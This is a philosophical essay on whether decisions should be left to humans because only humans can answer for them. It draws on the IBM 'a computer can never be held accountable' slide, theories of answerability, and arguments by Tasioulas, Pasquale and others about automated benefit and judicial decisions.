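# Answerability and the value of human decisions: whether humans should decide because they can be held to account

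## What it is to be answerable for a decision

Many people think that humans should make some decisions because a human can answer for them. We can ask an official who refused a pension, or a surgeon who chose to operate, to explain the choice, and we can blame or punish them if they chose badly. On this view, a machine should not make such decisions because there would be nobody to question or punish.

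The best-known statement of the argument is a single page, reputedly from an internal IBM training in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

The only surviving evidence for the slide's date and setting is a picture and one person's word. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it said the page came from an internal training in 1979. Someone had reportedly found it while going through their father's work documents, and a flood in 2019 destroyed it. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times and could not find the presentation, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The author is unknown, and no neighbouring pages survive to show which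 decisions the trainer had in mind or why accountability seemed to decide the question. Readers have had to supply the reasoning themselves. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze treats the slide as a warning about people losing any way to challenge a decision.

Whether the reasoning is any good depends first on what "accountable" means. The word covers several different relations between a person and an act. To distinguish them, suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit, and an official reads her file, concludes that she does not meet the conditions, and refuses. He is the decider, and she is the decision-subject, the person whom the decision is about and who bears its effects. In what sense is he responsible for the refusal?

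### Owning an act and answering for it

Gary Watson, an American philosopher, gave an influential reply to that kind of question in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he was responding to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever flows from her own values. Wolf thought such theories shallow because they ignore where the values came from, even though a traumatic childhood may have produced them. Watson agreed that there is more to responsibility than this, but denied that the part Wolf had criticised is shallow. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses where that person stands on questions of value. If the official refuses because he despises people who live on benefits, anyone who sees the contempt in his refusal learns something morally important about him.

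Accountability, Watson's other "face" of responsibility, involves other people, who demand certain conduct and respond adversely when someone fails to comply. It then matters whether this treatment is fair to him, and a wretched upbringing may count in his favour here even if his acts plainly express his values. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), puts Watson's idea in terms of sanctions, which are burdens that others impose on someone in response to how he acted. A person is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction him for it. *Holding others responsible* starts from Watson's remark that responsibility has three parts: someone is responsible *to* others *for* something. The slide mentions a computer and a decision but not the people to whom the computer would be responsible.

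When the claimant asks the official why he refused, she may have no interest in his character and no wish to see him punished, so neither of Watson's faces quite fits her question. David Shoemaker treats such questions separately, under answerability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) he argued that a complete theory needs three conceptions of responsibility, and in a 2015 book he tied each of them to something that people care about in one another. Talbert's (2016) review of that book, also titled *Responsibility from the Margins*, sets out the scheme. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, and the fitting responses are kinds of admiration and disdain. Accountability concerns the quality of her regard for others, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgment, to which other people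 respond with approval or disapproval and she responds with pride or regret.

Answerability involves the comparative question "Why did you F instead of not-F?", where F can be any act. So to be answerable for his refusal, the official must have had some consideration in mind and also have been able to see the facts in favour of granting the benefit as reasons and weigh them against the others. Someone who cannot do that had no alternative available in his own thinking, and Shoemaker holds that regret would make no sense for him.

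Shoemaker built the scheme to explain why people have mixed reactions to certain agents, in whom the kinds of responsibility separate. A psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, but Shoemaker does not count him answerable for ignoring other people's interests because he has so much trouble seeing them as reasons. Some autistic people may be answerable without being accountable, because they can compare reasons well but, as Shoemaker describes them, have difficulty with empathy. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being answerable, because it is out of place to disapprove of their moral judgment but not to demand that they feel what they have done to someone. Talbert doubts part of this and suspects that one kind of anger fits cruelty even if the cruel person could never take in its message. For the slide, though, the individual cases matter less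 than the general point that if the kinds of responsibility can separate in humans, showing that a machine lacks one of them does not show that it lacks the rest.

Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, rather than one of three. Her paper *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, builds on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her evaluative judgments, meaning her sense of what counts as a reason for what, because it makes sense to ask her to justify those things. To blame her is already to demand, at least implicitly, that she justify herself. Accountability is answerability for violating a moral obligation to others. Smith notes that by 2008 Scanlon no longer tied moral appraisal to even an implicit demand for justification.

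The disagreement is easiest to see in two stories Shoemaker tells about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, until she gives up hoping for anything else. In the other, she finds proof that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable over the flowers and accountable over the affairs, because only the affairs move her to sanction him. Smith imagines instead that Martha loses patience over the flowers too, and tells George with real resentment that she does not like carnations. Neither George nor what he did has changed, so it would be strange if he now bore a different kind of responsibility for it. The difference between the flowers and the affairs is how serious the failing is.

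This is a strong reply to anyone who infers what kind of responsibility a person has from how someone else reacts. It is weaker against Shoemaker's later book, where the kinds of responsibility differ according to the capacities of the person who acted.

Shoemaker and Smith disagree much less about decisions. Shoemaker's best examples of attributability without answerability are feelings, such as a mother's love for a son who has become a serial killer and whom she judges worthless. Smith thinks that even this love rests on reasons from their shared history, though she admits she cannot prove it. Refusing someone a benefit, by contrast, is a choice between alternatives based on reasons, and both philosophers would hold an ordinary adult answerable for it. They still dispute whether openness to sanction is a further kind of responsibility or only something that may happen to a person who is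 already answerable. Smith allows that legal punishment may have extra conditions.

There is enough agreement to define answerability. A person is answerable for a decision if others may properly ask for the reasons behind it and may expect that person to defend it, revise it or apologise for it.

### Reasons and causes

Nobody is answerable for her height. One can ask a person "Why are you so short?", and there may be a good reply, but as Smith points out, the question could only be a request for an explanation, not a justification.

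Someone who asks why a decision was made may want a justification or a causal explanation. Suppose the claimant asks the official why he refused her. He might say that according to the medical report she can dress and cook unaided, and that the rules make this decisive. He takes this to support the refusal, and she can argue with it by pointing out that the report is two years old or that he missed an exception to the rule. Or he might say that he had reached the end of a long shift and refuses more claims when he is tired. This may well be true, and may even explain the refusal better than the medical report does, but it does not justify the refusal. If he offered it as a defence, she would rightly think that he had not understood her question.

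A technician gives an explanation of this causal kind by showing which entries in the file pushed a computer's score below the threshold. The explanation could help the claimant by exposing a wrong entry, but it doesn't establish whether anybody would defend the score as a good reason for treating her this way. Goetze makes a similar point about an applicant whom an automated system has refused a loan. One problem is that even specialists cannot explain the outputs of some learning systems. Another is that an applicant who did get an intelligible explanation still could not challenge the computer directly, and might not know whom to petition instead.

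On Smith's account, a person can be answerable for a decision without having consciously reflected on her reasons or being able to remember them, as long as she had reasons and can reasonably be expected to defend them. Smith's critics cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people often reach a moral verdict first and make up the supporting reasons afterwards. She replied that Haidt's findings are compatible with her view because a quick intuition may itself contain a judgment about reasons, but she conceded that no experiment had yet settled whether it does.

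### Answering before blame

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes answering for an action from being blamed or punished for it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff 2009), he imagines that you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You would not yet be entitled to blame me, but you could expect me to explain, and could criticise me if I shrugged and walked off. I am already answerable for the damage, but whether I am also liable to blame depends on what I say.

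I might justify hitting your car by saying that it was the only way to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. Or I might excuse it by saying that I maintain my own car conscientiously and the steering suddenly failed. Either reply can avert blame, but in giving it I accept that damaging your car was something I did and must answer to you for. If I say instead that Jones was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious at the wheel, I deny that there is anything for me to answer for.

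Duff finds the same order in a criminal trial. On a charge of wounding, the prosecution must prove that the defendant caused the wound intentionally or recklessly. He has nothing to answer for in that court until it does. The court may then presume him guilty, but he can defeat the presumption with evidence that he acted in self-defence or under duress, and the prosecution must then disprove that defence. Answerability is therefore necessary for liability but not sufficient.

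The scheme can also classify what an official at the benefit office might say about a refusal. "The rules required it" is a justification, and "The hospital sent me somebody else's records" is an excuse. "The computer decided" belongs with the cases of Jones and the unconscious driver, because the official who says it does not accept that the refusal was their own decision.

*Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out that a person must have certain capacities when others call him to answer, as well as when he acted. An official who decided competently but has since developed severe dementia may be unable to answer now. The chapter also holds that those who call someone to answer must be ready to listen. A hearing at which nothing the official said could make a difference would only look like answering.

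### The forum

Scholars of public administration ask less about what sort of being can answer for a decision than about whether an arrangement for answering exists. The standard model comes from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences.

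For the official who refused the benefit, the forums might include his superior, an appeal tribunal and a parliamentary committee. The consequences need not be formal. A minister may have to resign under an unwritten rule, and having to give an account in front of television cameras can itself damage a career. Bovens chose the mild word "consequences" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress for people. He sides with those who say that giving an account without any possible sanction is not accountability, though this is disputed. The meaning of "answerability" also varies. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* reserves the word for the step in which the actor gives reasons, while Bovens connects it with the forum's power to interrogate.

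By this standard, much of what people call accountability does not qualify. An agency that publishes its decision rules on a website is transparent, which may give a forum the information it needs, but transparency does not require any particular body to scrutinise the agency. Consulting claimants before the agency writes the rules is also valuable, but it is participation, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens traces the word's roots to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today people expect rulers to account to their subjects instead.

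An actor can be answerable in the philosophers' sense without being accountable in the administrators' sense, and vice versa. A despot's clerk who refuses pensions on a whim is answerable as Smith uses the term, because it makes sense to demand a justification from him even if nobody is in a position to do so. He is not accountable as Bovens uses the term, because there is no forum. A public agency can be an actor in Bovens's model, since it can report to parliament, defend itself and suffer for its failures, even though philosophers disagree about whether an agency has judgments of its own. The slide's "can never" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean that no institution calls computers to account, which institutions could in principle change, or that a computer is not the sort of thing that could answer, even if institutions tried to make it do so.

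### The responsibility gap

A computer cannot answer for what it does, but people often answer for things that cannot answer for themselves, as an owner answers for a badly kept boiler. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break this pattern. Traditionally, he wrote, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for the consequences of its operation. But the maker of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. According to the definition quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a gap opens when the usual ways of ascribing responsibility no longer fit people's sense of justice, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's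 actions" to assume responsibility for them.

On the familiar account that Goetze explains, you are responsible for something only if you controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what you were doing. A system undermines people's control when it decides without anyone's approval, and their knowledge when nobody can predict its outputs. If dozens of people built and deployed the system, each may also have contributed so little that they seem to bear only a small share of the responsibility.

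*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* discusses one of Matthias's cases, a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its makers did everything they could to keep it from missing a cancer but took far less care to prevent false alarms. A false alarm does not kill the patient, but it can cost her a lot of money and cause her great distress. If the program produces a significant number of false alarms, who is responsible for them? Many readers will say the company is, since it chose that trade-off. To rule out this answer, *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* changes the case so that the program was built by scattered contributors working on parts of the project in a garage, and there is no company to hold responsible.

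A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm or a decision calls for someone to be responsible and nobody fittingly is. Such gaps don't require a machine. A ship can sink through a mixture of sloppy maintenance, risky routing and crew error with no person or group fully responsible for the deaths. Some philosophers doubt that machines create gaps of their own. Peter Königs has called the gap a philosophical mirage, arguing that it could arise only where the bad outcome was not due to anyone's carelessness or malice, and that most alleged cases fail this test. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* cautions that even if there is always somebody to sanction, there may still be nobody who can give the reasons for a decision. For example, an agency could dismiss the manager who bought the benefit software and still be unable to tell the claimant why her case came out as it did.

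### Four versions of a refusal

The benefit case can now take four forms. In each of them the same claimant receives the same refusal.

| Version | Who or what settles the claim | Who gives the claimant reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The official's decision | An official who has read the file | The same official |
| The signed recommendation | An official who approves a machine's proposal | The official, who may lean on the machine's analysis |
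| The agency's answer | A machine | The agency, through its staff |
| The machine's own reasons | A machine | The machine |

The signed recommendation is the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must approve, or can override, what a machine proposes. Formally, the official decides. But if he signs every proposal within seconds, it is more accurate to say that the machine decides and the official only signs, which makes this version closer to the agency's answer than its name suggests. In the last version, the machine sends the claimant a reasoned letter and replies to her objections. This version leaves open whether that counts as answering or is only text in the form of an answer.

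### The argument in premises

The slide's two lines do not make a complete argument. One is about what computers are like and the other about what they must not do, and something has to connect them. The simplest way to fill in the connection is this:

1. Whoever, or whatever, makes a management decision must be able to answer for it.
2. A computer can never answer for a decision.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

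This argument is valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. The conclusion depends mostly on the first premise, which the slide omits.

Many people who find the slide compelling probably hold a milder view, that *somebody* must be able to answer for every management decision. This is much harder to deny, since a state that cut off people's income with nobody able to say why, or put it right, would be doing something badly wrong. But if the milder view replaces the first premise, the conclusion no longer follows. The agency's answer is a counterexample. A machine settles the claim and cannot answer for it, but suppose the head of the agency can. She defends the refusal before a tribunal, reverses it if the defence fails, and apologises. Both premises are then true, but the computer has still made the decision, so the conclusion is false.

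Someone who holds only the milder principle can repair the argument only by adding that when a computer decides, nobody else can fittingly answer for the decision. This amounts to claiming that the responsibility gap exists for computers in general, so her case against machine decisions is then only as good as the case for the gap.

The argument can also fail if "accountable" means different things in its two premises. It seems plain that no one can punish a computer in any way that matters to it, and it is plausible that whoever decides about a person's income should be able to give reasons. But the first claim is about sanction and the second is about reasons, so together they entail nothing about who should decide. A defender of the argument has to claim either that deciders must be open to sanction and computers are not, or that deciders must be able to give and defend reasons and computers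 cannot. These are different arguments, and a machine that learned to defend its decisions would threaten only the argument from reasons.

### What the value is, and what it supports

Answerability might be valuable as a means to better decisions. Officials who expect questions may read files more carefully, and questioning may bring mistakes to light. Bovens's three ways of assessing accountability include a learning perspective of this sort, along with a democratic and a constitutional one. If answerability is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, its worth depends on evidence about whether it improves them, and a machine that made fewer mistakes might do more for claimants than an official whom they can question.

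The value might instead lie in what the decider owes to the person affected by the decision. Perhaps whoever took away the claimant's income owes her a justification, whether or not giving it improves the next decision. Goetze's complaint about automated decisions is at least partly of this type, since it is meant to hold however reliably the system reaches the right result.

The choice matters a great deal in the case of the signed recommendation. The agency might blame the official for every error in the machine's proposals, including errors he could not have detected, and this might frighten the whole office into greater care. Judged by results alone, the practice might be acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a long-standing objection that justifying blame purely by its effects could, in exceptional cases, favour blaming people known to be innocent. The claimant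 would also still have no explanation, because the official who takes the blame does not know why the machine proposed to refuse her.

Showing that the agency owes the claimant something of value in a human decision is not enough to show that a human should have decision authority, which is the right to make a decision that others must treat as settling the matter. Even if a refusal from a person who has read her file has a value to the claimant that a machine's refusal lacks, other things might outweigh it, such as an eight-month wait for a human decision while she has no income. The agency might also provide that value without giving any official the authority. Someone could go through the file with her and take her objections seriously, while the machine's finding stood until a tribunal overturned it. Authority also doesn't have to come from the value of a human decision in the particular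 case. The official may have the right to settle her claim simply because a legislature gave it to his office.

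## The view that whoever decides must be able to give reasons and defend them

On one reading, the premise missing from the IBM slide is that a decider must be able to give reasons for a decision and defend them, whether or not anybody could punish the decider for it. When the woman who lost her claim asks why, whoever or whatever refused it must be able to tell her which considerations led to the refusal and answer her objections.

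The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends this view in detail in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He asks whether machines could serve the rule of law better than judges do, and complains that most people who answer focus too much on what a court decides and too little on how it decides. He examines an ambitious proposal in which machines replace appeal judges and issue binding decisions. He tests it against consistency in applying rules, the value on which machines look strongest.

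### The rule of law and the people under it

Tasioulas prefers a thin conception of the rule of law, which covers only form and procedure, while some writers extend the term to democracy, human rights and most other things that make a legal system good. He takes its content from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight principles. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in line with the laws they have announced. One reason for using the thin conception is that we already have words for justice and legitimacy and don't need another. It is also the easiest conception for machines to satisfy, since every added value would be another requirement they could fail to meet.

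The argument depends on Fuller's last principle, congruence between the law and what officials do. If the published rules grant a benefit to anyone who cannot dress unaided, but officials refuse everyone who lives with relatives, people cannot use the rules to plan. Eugene Volokh, Richard Susskind and Cass Sunstein have each stressed that machines might do well on congruence, because designers can hope to build systems less prone to tiredness, corruption and prejudice than human officials.

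But a decision can match the law by luck. If an official tosses a coin and refuses a claimant who does not qualify, his refusal conforms to the rules, though he has not followed them. To decide whether that is enough for congruence, Tasioulas asks what the eight principles are for. He thinks they mainly serve rational autonomy, a person's capacity to step back from her desires, habits and the pressure of others, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on her own judgment. Clear and stable laws let people take the law into account when they do this. When officials then ignore the law, they defeat plans that people made sensibly.

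If the point of the rule of law is to respect this capacity, it may matter how officials reach their decisions as well as what they decide. Tasioulas compares choosing a life partner. We want to choose well, but we also want the choice to be ours, even if our parents or a government data analyst would choose better. This shows that process can matter to the person who is choosing. The claimant isn't choosing anything, though, and the case against machine judges needs process to matter to people on the receiving end of someone else's decision. Tasioulas supplies that part of the argument mainly through explainability and answerability. (He adds a third value, reciprocity, which belongs with the idea that a human decision is a form of respect.)

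### What an explanation has to do

In the model case, a judge explains her decision by citing law that the litigants could have consulted before they acted. The losing party can then understand the decision, check it against the law and challenge it if it is wrong. They can also see whether the judge engaged with their arguments, and they have some assurance that she reached this result because the law required it.

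Tasioulas raises three increasingly serious doubts about whether machine learning can offer all this. An explanation may be unavailable, because a firm keeps its algorithm secret or because even the engineers cannot follow how the system reaches its outputs. If there is an explanation, only specialists may understand it. Even an intelligible explanation may be of the wrong kind. Researchers found that a system they had trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina, which apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, bases its predictions on facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. Even a clear explanation of one of its predictions would not show the losing side why it ought to lose.

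Finally, a machine might produce a good legal justification that had no influence on its decision. Tasioulas calls this a "fool's gold" version of congruence, and notes that in some cases the system that writes the explanation is separate from the one that made the decision. It is disputed whether machines' stated reasons are ever their real ones. When they are not, the claimant learns only that someone could defend the refusal, not why she was refused.

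### Standing behind a decision

Now suppose engineers solve all of this by going back to an older kind of program, an expert system whose rules anyone can read. It refuses the claimant under rule 12, and her letter truthfully cites that rule. Tasioulas thinks this still falls short, because nobody has committed to the refusal. A human judge makes commitments at three levels: to follow the law at all, to keep her decisions in line with it, and to give this particular ruling as the one the law requires. She makes them by exercising her own rational autonomy, so she can take responsibility for the ruling, and litigants can treat her as answerable for it. He argues that the idea of a commitment does not apply to a machine, because a machine cannot consider whether to serve this legal system.

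He holds that receiving a decision from someone answerable for it has intrinsic value, and his evidence is that people value this even when they think the decision was wrong. Litigants sometimes want their day in court even though they expect to lose. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors, though she herself would prefer the algorithm.

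I think these preferences are weak evidence that answerability matters. Offenders may think a human judge is more likely to pity them, and a litigant with a hopeless case may want someone to listen. To isolate answerability, we would have to hold fixed the result, the chance of leniency and the quality of the explanation, then ask whether it still matters that someone must answer for the decision. It plausibly matters somewhat, but the examples don't show how much.

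An obvious reply is that people are responsible for what the machine does, since somebody chose its training data and somebody decided to install it. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but he distinguishes the distal answerability that designers and adopters owe to everyone the system affects from the direct answerability that a judge owes to the person whose case she decided. For example, the head of a benefits agency can explain why it bought the software and why she finds its error rate acceptable. But if the software refuses a claim, she did not make that decision and may not know the reason for it.

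Tasioulas's conclusion is much weaker than the slide's "must never". He writes in his abstract that considerations of process do not by themselves show that machines can "never, in any context, properly replace human judges". Faster and more accurate decisions could outweigh what people lose, and he expects the balance to differ with the area of law and the resources available. Machines might replace judges in some settings and work alongside them in others.

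His argument also covers fewer decisions than the slide does, because it concerns officials who apply public rules, such as one who refuses a disability benefit. A manager who picks one of two suppliers is not applying a law that the suppliers could have read in advance, so an argument from congruence gives her no reason to keep the choice away from a computer.

### A right answer without a rationale

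Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, defends a stronger conclusion with a thought experiment. In one universe, physical laws determine everything, and a Martian who knows all the physics can predict every word a human judge will write by tracking particles. In another, statistical patterns in existing texts determine all future texts, and a "syntax monster" uses those patterns to predict judgments word for word. The people of each universe let their creature replace their judges, and it rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. If the Martian answers truthfully, he can only say that the arrangement of particles would have led a human judge to print this ruling. The monster can only cite regularities in strings of English characters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave without paying, because neither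 creature has offered even a purported reason why he owes the money.

A verdict needs a rationale, meaning a consideration that the decider actually based it on and that is at least the right sort of thing to justify it. Many other products don't need one. An economist's readers would lose nothing if she let the monster write her daily market forecast, because she works from correlations too. The objection would hold even if machines made no mistakes, since both creatures are perfectly accurate, and even if they weren't opaque, since Tom might understand the monster's answer completely. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that all data-driven AI, however advanced, works as the monster does, by predicting what humans would regard as the correct decision.

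This last step is the weakest part of the argument. He assumes that the systems in question work by correlation and sets aside any other kind as science fiction. Critics may object that human reasoning also arises from neural processes that have nothing to do with reasons. He replies that reasoning is a higher-level phenomenon that emerges from neurons, whereas a machine's statistics are already its higher level, with only electrical activity beneath them. But his opponents can ask why reasoning could not emerge from statistics in turn. If it could, the thought experiment would still show what a verdict needs, but not that machines must lack it.

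He also requires very little of a rationale. An official who applies a rule mechanically has one, because a rule is the right sort of thing to justify a decision, and he grants in a note that even a tyrant's whim counts. This protects him from the charge of idealising human judges, but it also makes what machines lack look less valuable. The despot's clerk who refuses pensions on a whim has a rationale in this sense, but I doubt that a claimant would rather face him than the monster, which at least gets her case right. A rationale isn't worth much to her unless she can argue with it and someone listens.

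### Reasons in reply to the claimant

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, makes this demand in administrative law, the law that governs decisions by public bodies. He argues that in many cases humans should give the reasons for a decision in response to applicants' arguments, and that an automated decision accompanied by reasons is not enough.

One of his examples is close to the signed recommendation. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, with a supporting analysis. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign it. The department aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

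Five minutes might be long enough to catch an invented fact, but Pasquale has a further objection that would apply even to a flawless draft. It rests on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. A statute required the minister to consider representations about the land, and he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues" in the documents. Assistants could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of the arguments' merits. Justice Kiefel added that he had to appreciate who was making the representations.

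If that is what considering a case involves, a referee who signs an analysis by somebody or something else has not considered the case, however good the analysis is. The duty in *Tickner* would also forbid a minister to leave all the thinking to a clerk, so comparing the software to a clerk who drafts for a judge doesn't help the referee. Pasquale also rejects the comparison, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while generative AI only predicts the next word.

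Pasquale acknowledges that the duty is hard to apply and that not every legal system has it. American courts in similar cases ask for a satisfactory explanation and put less emphasis on consideration. In another Australian case the submissions ran to over 700 pages, and he would require a minister to consider only the core arguments and the points that might decide the matter. He also exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as the driver can appeal to a person within a reasonable time. The exemption makes sense if people need reasons so that they can contest decisions, since the driver has almost nothing to contest. A disability claim usually leaves more to contest, because it involves conflicting medical reports and vague criteria.

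A human who wants to give proper reasons may be unable to if the machine's reasons are hidden. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone describes the self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims had no information about why a family had received its score. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

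Suppose an official in that position reads our claimant's file and thinks she qualifies, but the machine recommends refusal. The recommendation may be based on an inconsistency he overlooked, or on her postcode. He can't tell which, so he is guessing if he follows it and guessing if he overrides it. If he follows it only when he already agrees, he might as well not have it. To defend the decision he signs, he needs to know which considerations counted for and against her in the machine's proposal, and roughly how much, so that he can compare them with his own.

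### Could someone else supply the reasons?

Tasioulas, Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Pasquale all assume that the reasons for a decision must come from whoever made it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reject this assumption in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually support the act. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, but justifying it requires only normative ones, which people other than the decider can also give. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain how it works.

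Like Tasioulas, Babic and colleagues say that explanations engineers construct after the event can be "fool's gold". One popular method takes a single refused loan applicant, whom they call Steve, and fits a simple model to cases like his. Steve might learn from it that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the simple model for the next applicant would be different, and neither is the model the bank used. Tasioulas takes such problems as a reason to value deciders who can tell us what moved them. Babic and colleagues think we should stop asking what moved the decider and ask for an explanation of the decision itself, whoever or whatever made it.

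They draw an analogy with an appeal court. An appeal judge does not investigate the trial judge's true motives, and asks only whether he made legal errors and whether the reasons he gave are sound. The analogy is right about motives, but the appeal judge still reviews reasons that the trial judge gave. If trial judges gave only their decisions, without reasons, she would have to work out the justification herself, and it would be less clear whose decision the parties had received.

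Suppose a machine refuses the claimant, and the next day an official writes her a letter with sound reasons for the refusal. Whether he has justified it to her depends on what he would have done if the reasons had supported granting the benefit. If he would have granted it, he has decided the claim afresh and can answer for that decision like any other official. If his job was to defend whatever the machine produced, he is acting as an advocate for its decision. Every sentence in his letter may be true, but he would have written much the same letter if the machine had refused her for a terrible reason.

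Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that fresh review by a human judge would make the machine redundant. Reviewing only appealed cases would not help, in his view, because every loser would appeal on the ground that the decision lacked a rationale. That may be true of lawsuits, where one side normally loses, but a claimant who receives her benefit has nothing to appeal. An agency could therefore let a machine grant claims and have officials decide every case it did not grant. The machine would save a great deal of work without refusing anyone. His more serious worry is the practical one that an overworked reviewer will be tempted to affirm a persuasive justification written by the machine.

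### What the claimant loses

In the best version of the advocate's letter, the claimant really does not qualify, the official explains why, and he tells her honestly that he did not make the decision. She has lost no money she was entitled to. She can check the reasons against the rules and appeal if she finds a mistake. What is she missing?

An applicant who is given a good reason for a refusal can't rule out that the machine refused her for a bad one and an official found the good one afterwards. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs. It is transparent and otherwise fair, but it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system perfectly and still not trust it. But suppose the hospital conceals the rule about cars and a doctor gives a medical reason for each refusal afterwards.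 Because there are too few organs, the doctor will usually be able to find a respectable one, and the patients who lost out because of their cars will never know why.

This is most worrying in borderline cases. Two claimants with the same ambiguous medical report might get different results because one has dual nationality, and a competent official could defend either result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that in many legal cases there is no single right outcome in advance, and the outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it. Finding good reasons afterwards cannot replace that process.

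An audit could do some of this. Babic and colleagues want a justification for the way a system distributes benefits and harms, and investigators who examined thousands of refusals might well discover the effect of dual nationality. They might protect the claimant better than an official's account of his own motives, which he may not know or may not admit. The loss is real, but having an answerable decider isn't the only way to prevent it.

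The claimant has also lost the chance to influence the decision. The judge Kristina Stern writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that judges commonly understand judging as reasoning towards a conclusion, not back from one. Someone still doing that may change his mind because of what the claimant tells him, whereas the advocate will only try to rebut it. A reviewer with the power to reverse the refusal could give her this chance back, even though he did not make the original decision.

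Only the original decider can truthfully tell the claimant, "I refused you, and this is why." Tasioulas values this direct answerability but leaves open how much it matters. It seems to me a modest good once the claimant has honest reasons, a check on the system's hidden factors and a reviewer who can change the result. She might reasonably give it up to avoid waiting eight months for an official.

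### Human deciders who give no reasons

Human judges do not always meet this standard either, and critics say their published reasons are often rationalisations too. Tasioulas says whether this is true needs investigation, but replies that human judging at least allows for real explanation and answerability, which people can hope for. That possibility is little help to a claimant whose official decided her case before opening her file, though it does entitle her to demand better from him.

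Juries are a harder case for this view because they give no reasons. Stern raised them in her reply to Tasioulas at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). Nobody can test whether a jury followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts its verdicts. She suggests that the problem with automated judging may therefore be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation.

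Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits this objection is powerful. He might reply that juries settle questions of fact, for which correlations are good enough, but then he would have to accept machines as jurors. Or he might say that each juror has a rationale for her own vote, although the jury as a body has none to announce. He is not sure that any reply fully succeeds, and he would limit his argument to trials without juries if necessary.

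The reply about individual jurors seems the better one, but it defends only the claim that deciders must *have* reasons. Jurors don't have to state their reasons or defend them to the person they convict. Anyone who accepts juries must therefore explain why a defendant facing prison can go without stated reasons when a benefit claimant must have them. There may be a good explanation, such as the value of having ordinary citizens take part in judging, but anyone who gives it concedes that other values can sometimes take the place of stated reasons.

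### How the view ranks the four refusals

On this view, the official's own decision is the best of the four, provided he read the file and would have granted the claim if the reasons had favoured it.

The signed recommendation can rank close behind. If the official can see the machine's reasons, compares them with his own reading of the file and takes the claimant's objections seriously, he can defend the refusal as his own. Stern cites reports that some Chinese courts use a platform called Phoenix to draft judgments, which a judge then reviews and signs. We could rank such a judgment only if we knew what the judge did before signing it. If the benefit official signs within seconds, I would rank the signed recommendation below the agency's answer, because the claimant is told that the official refused for reasons the official never weighed.

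As it stands, the agency's answer does not meet the requirement, because the machine made the decision and cannot defend it. The claimant gets distal answerability from the people who chose the system. If the head of the agency can also reverse the refusal and considers the case with an open mind, he or she is answerable to the claimant for upholding the refusal.

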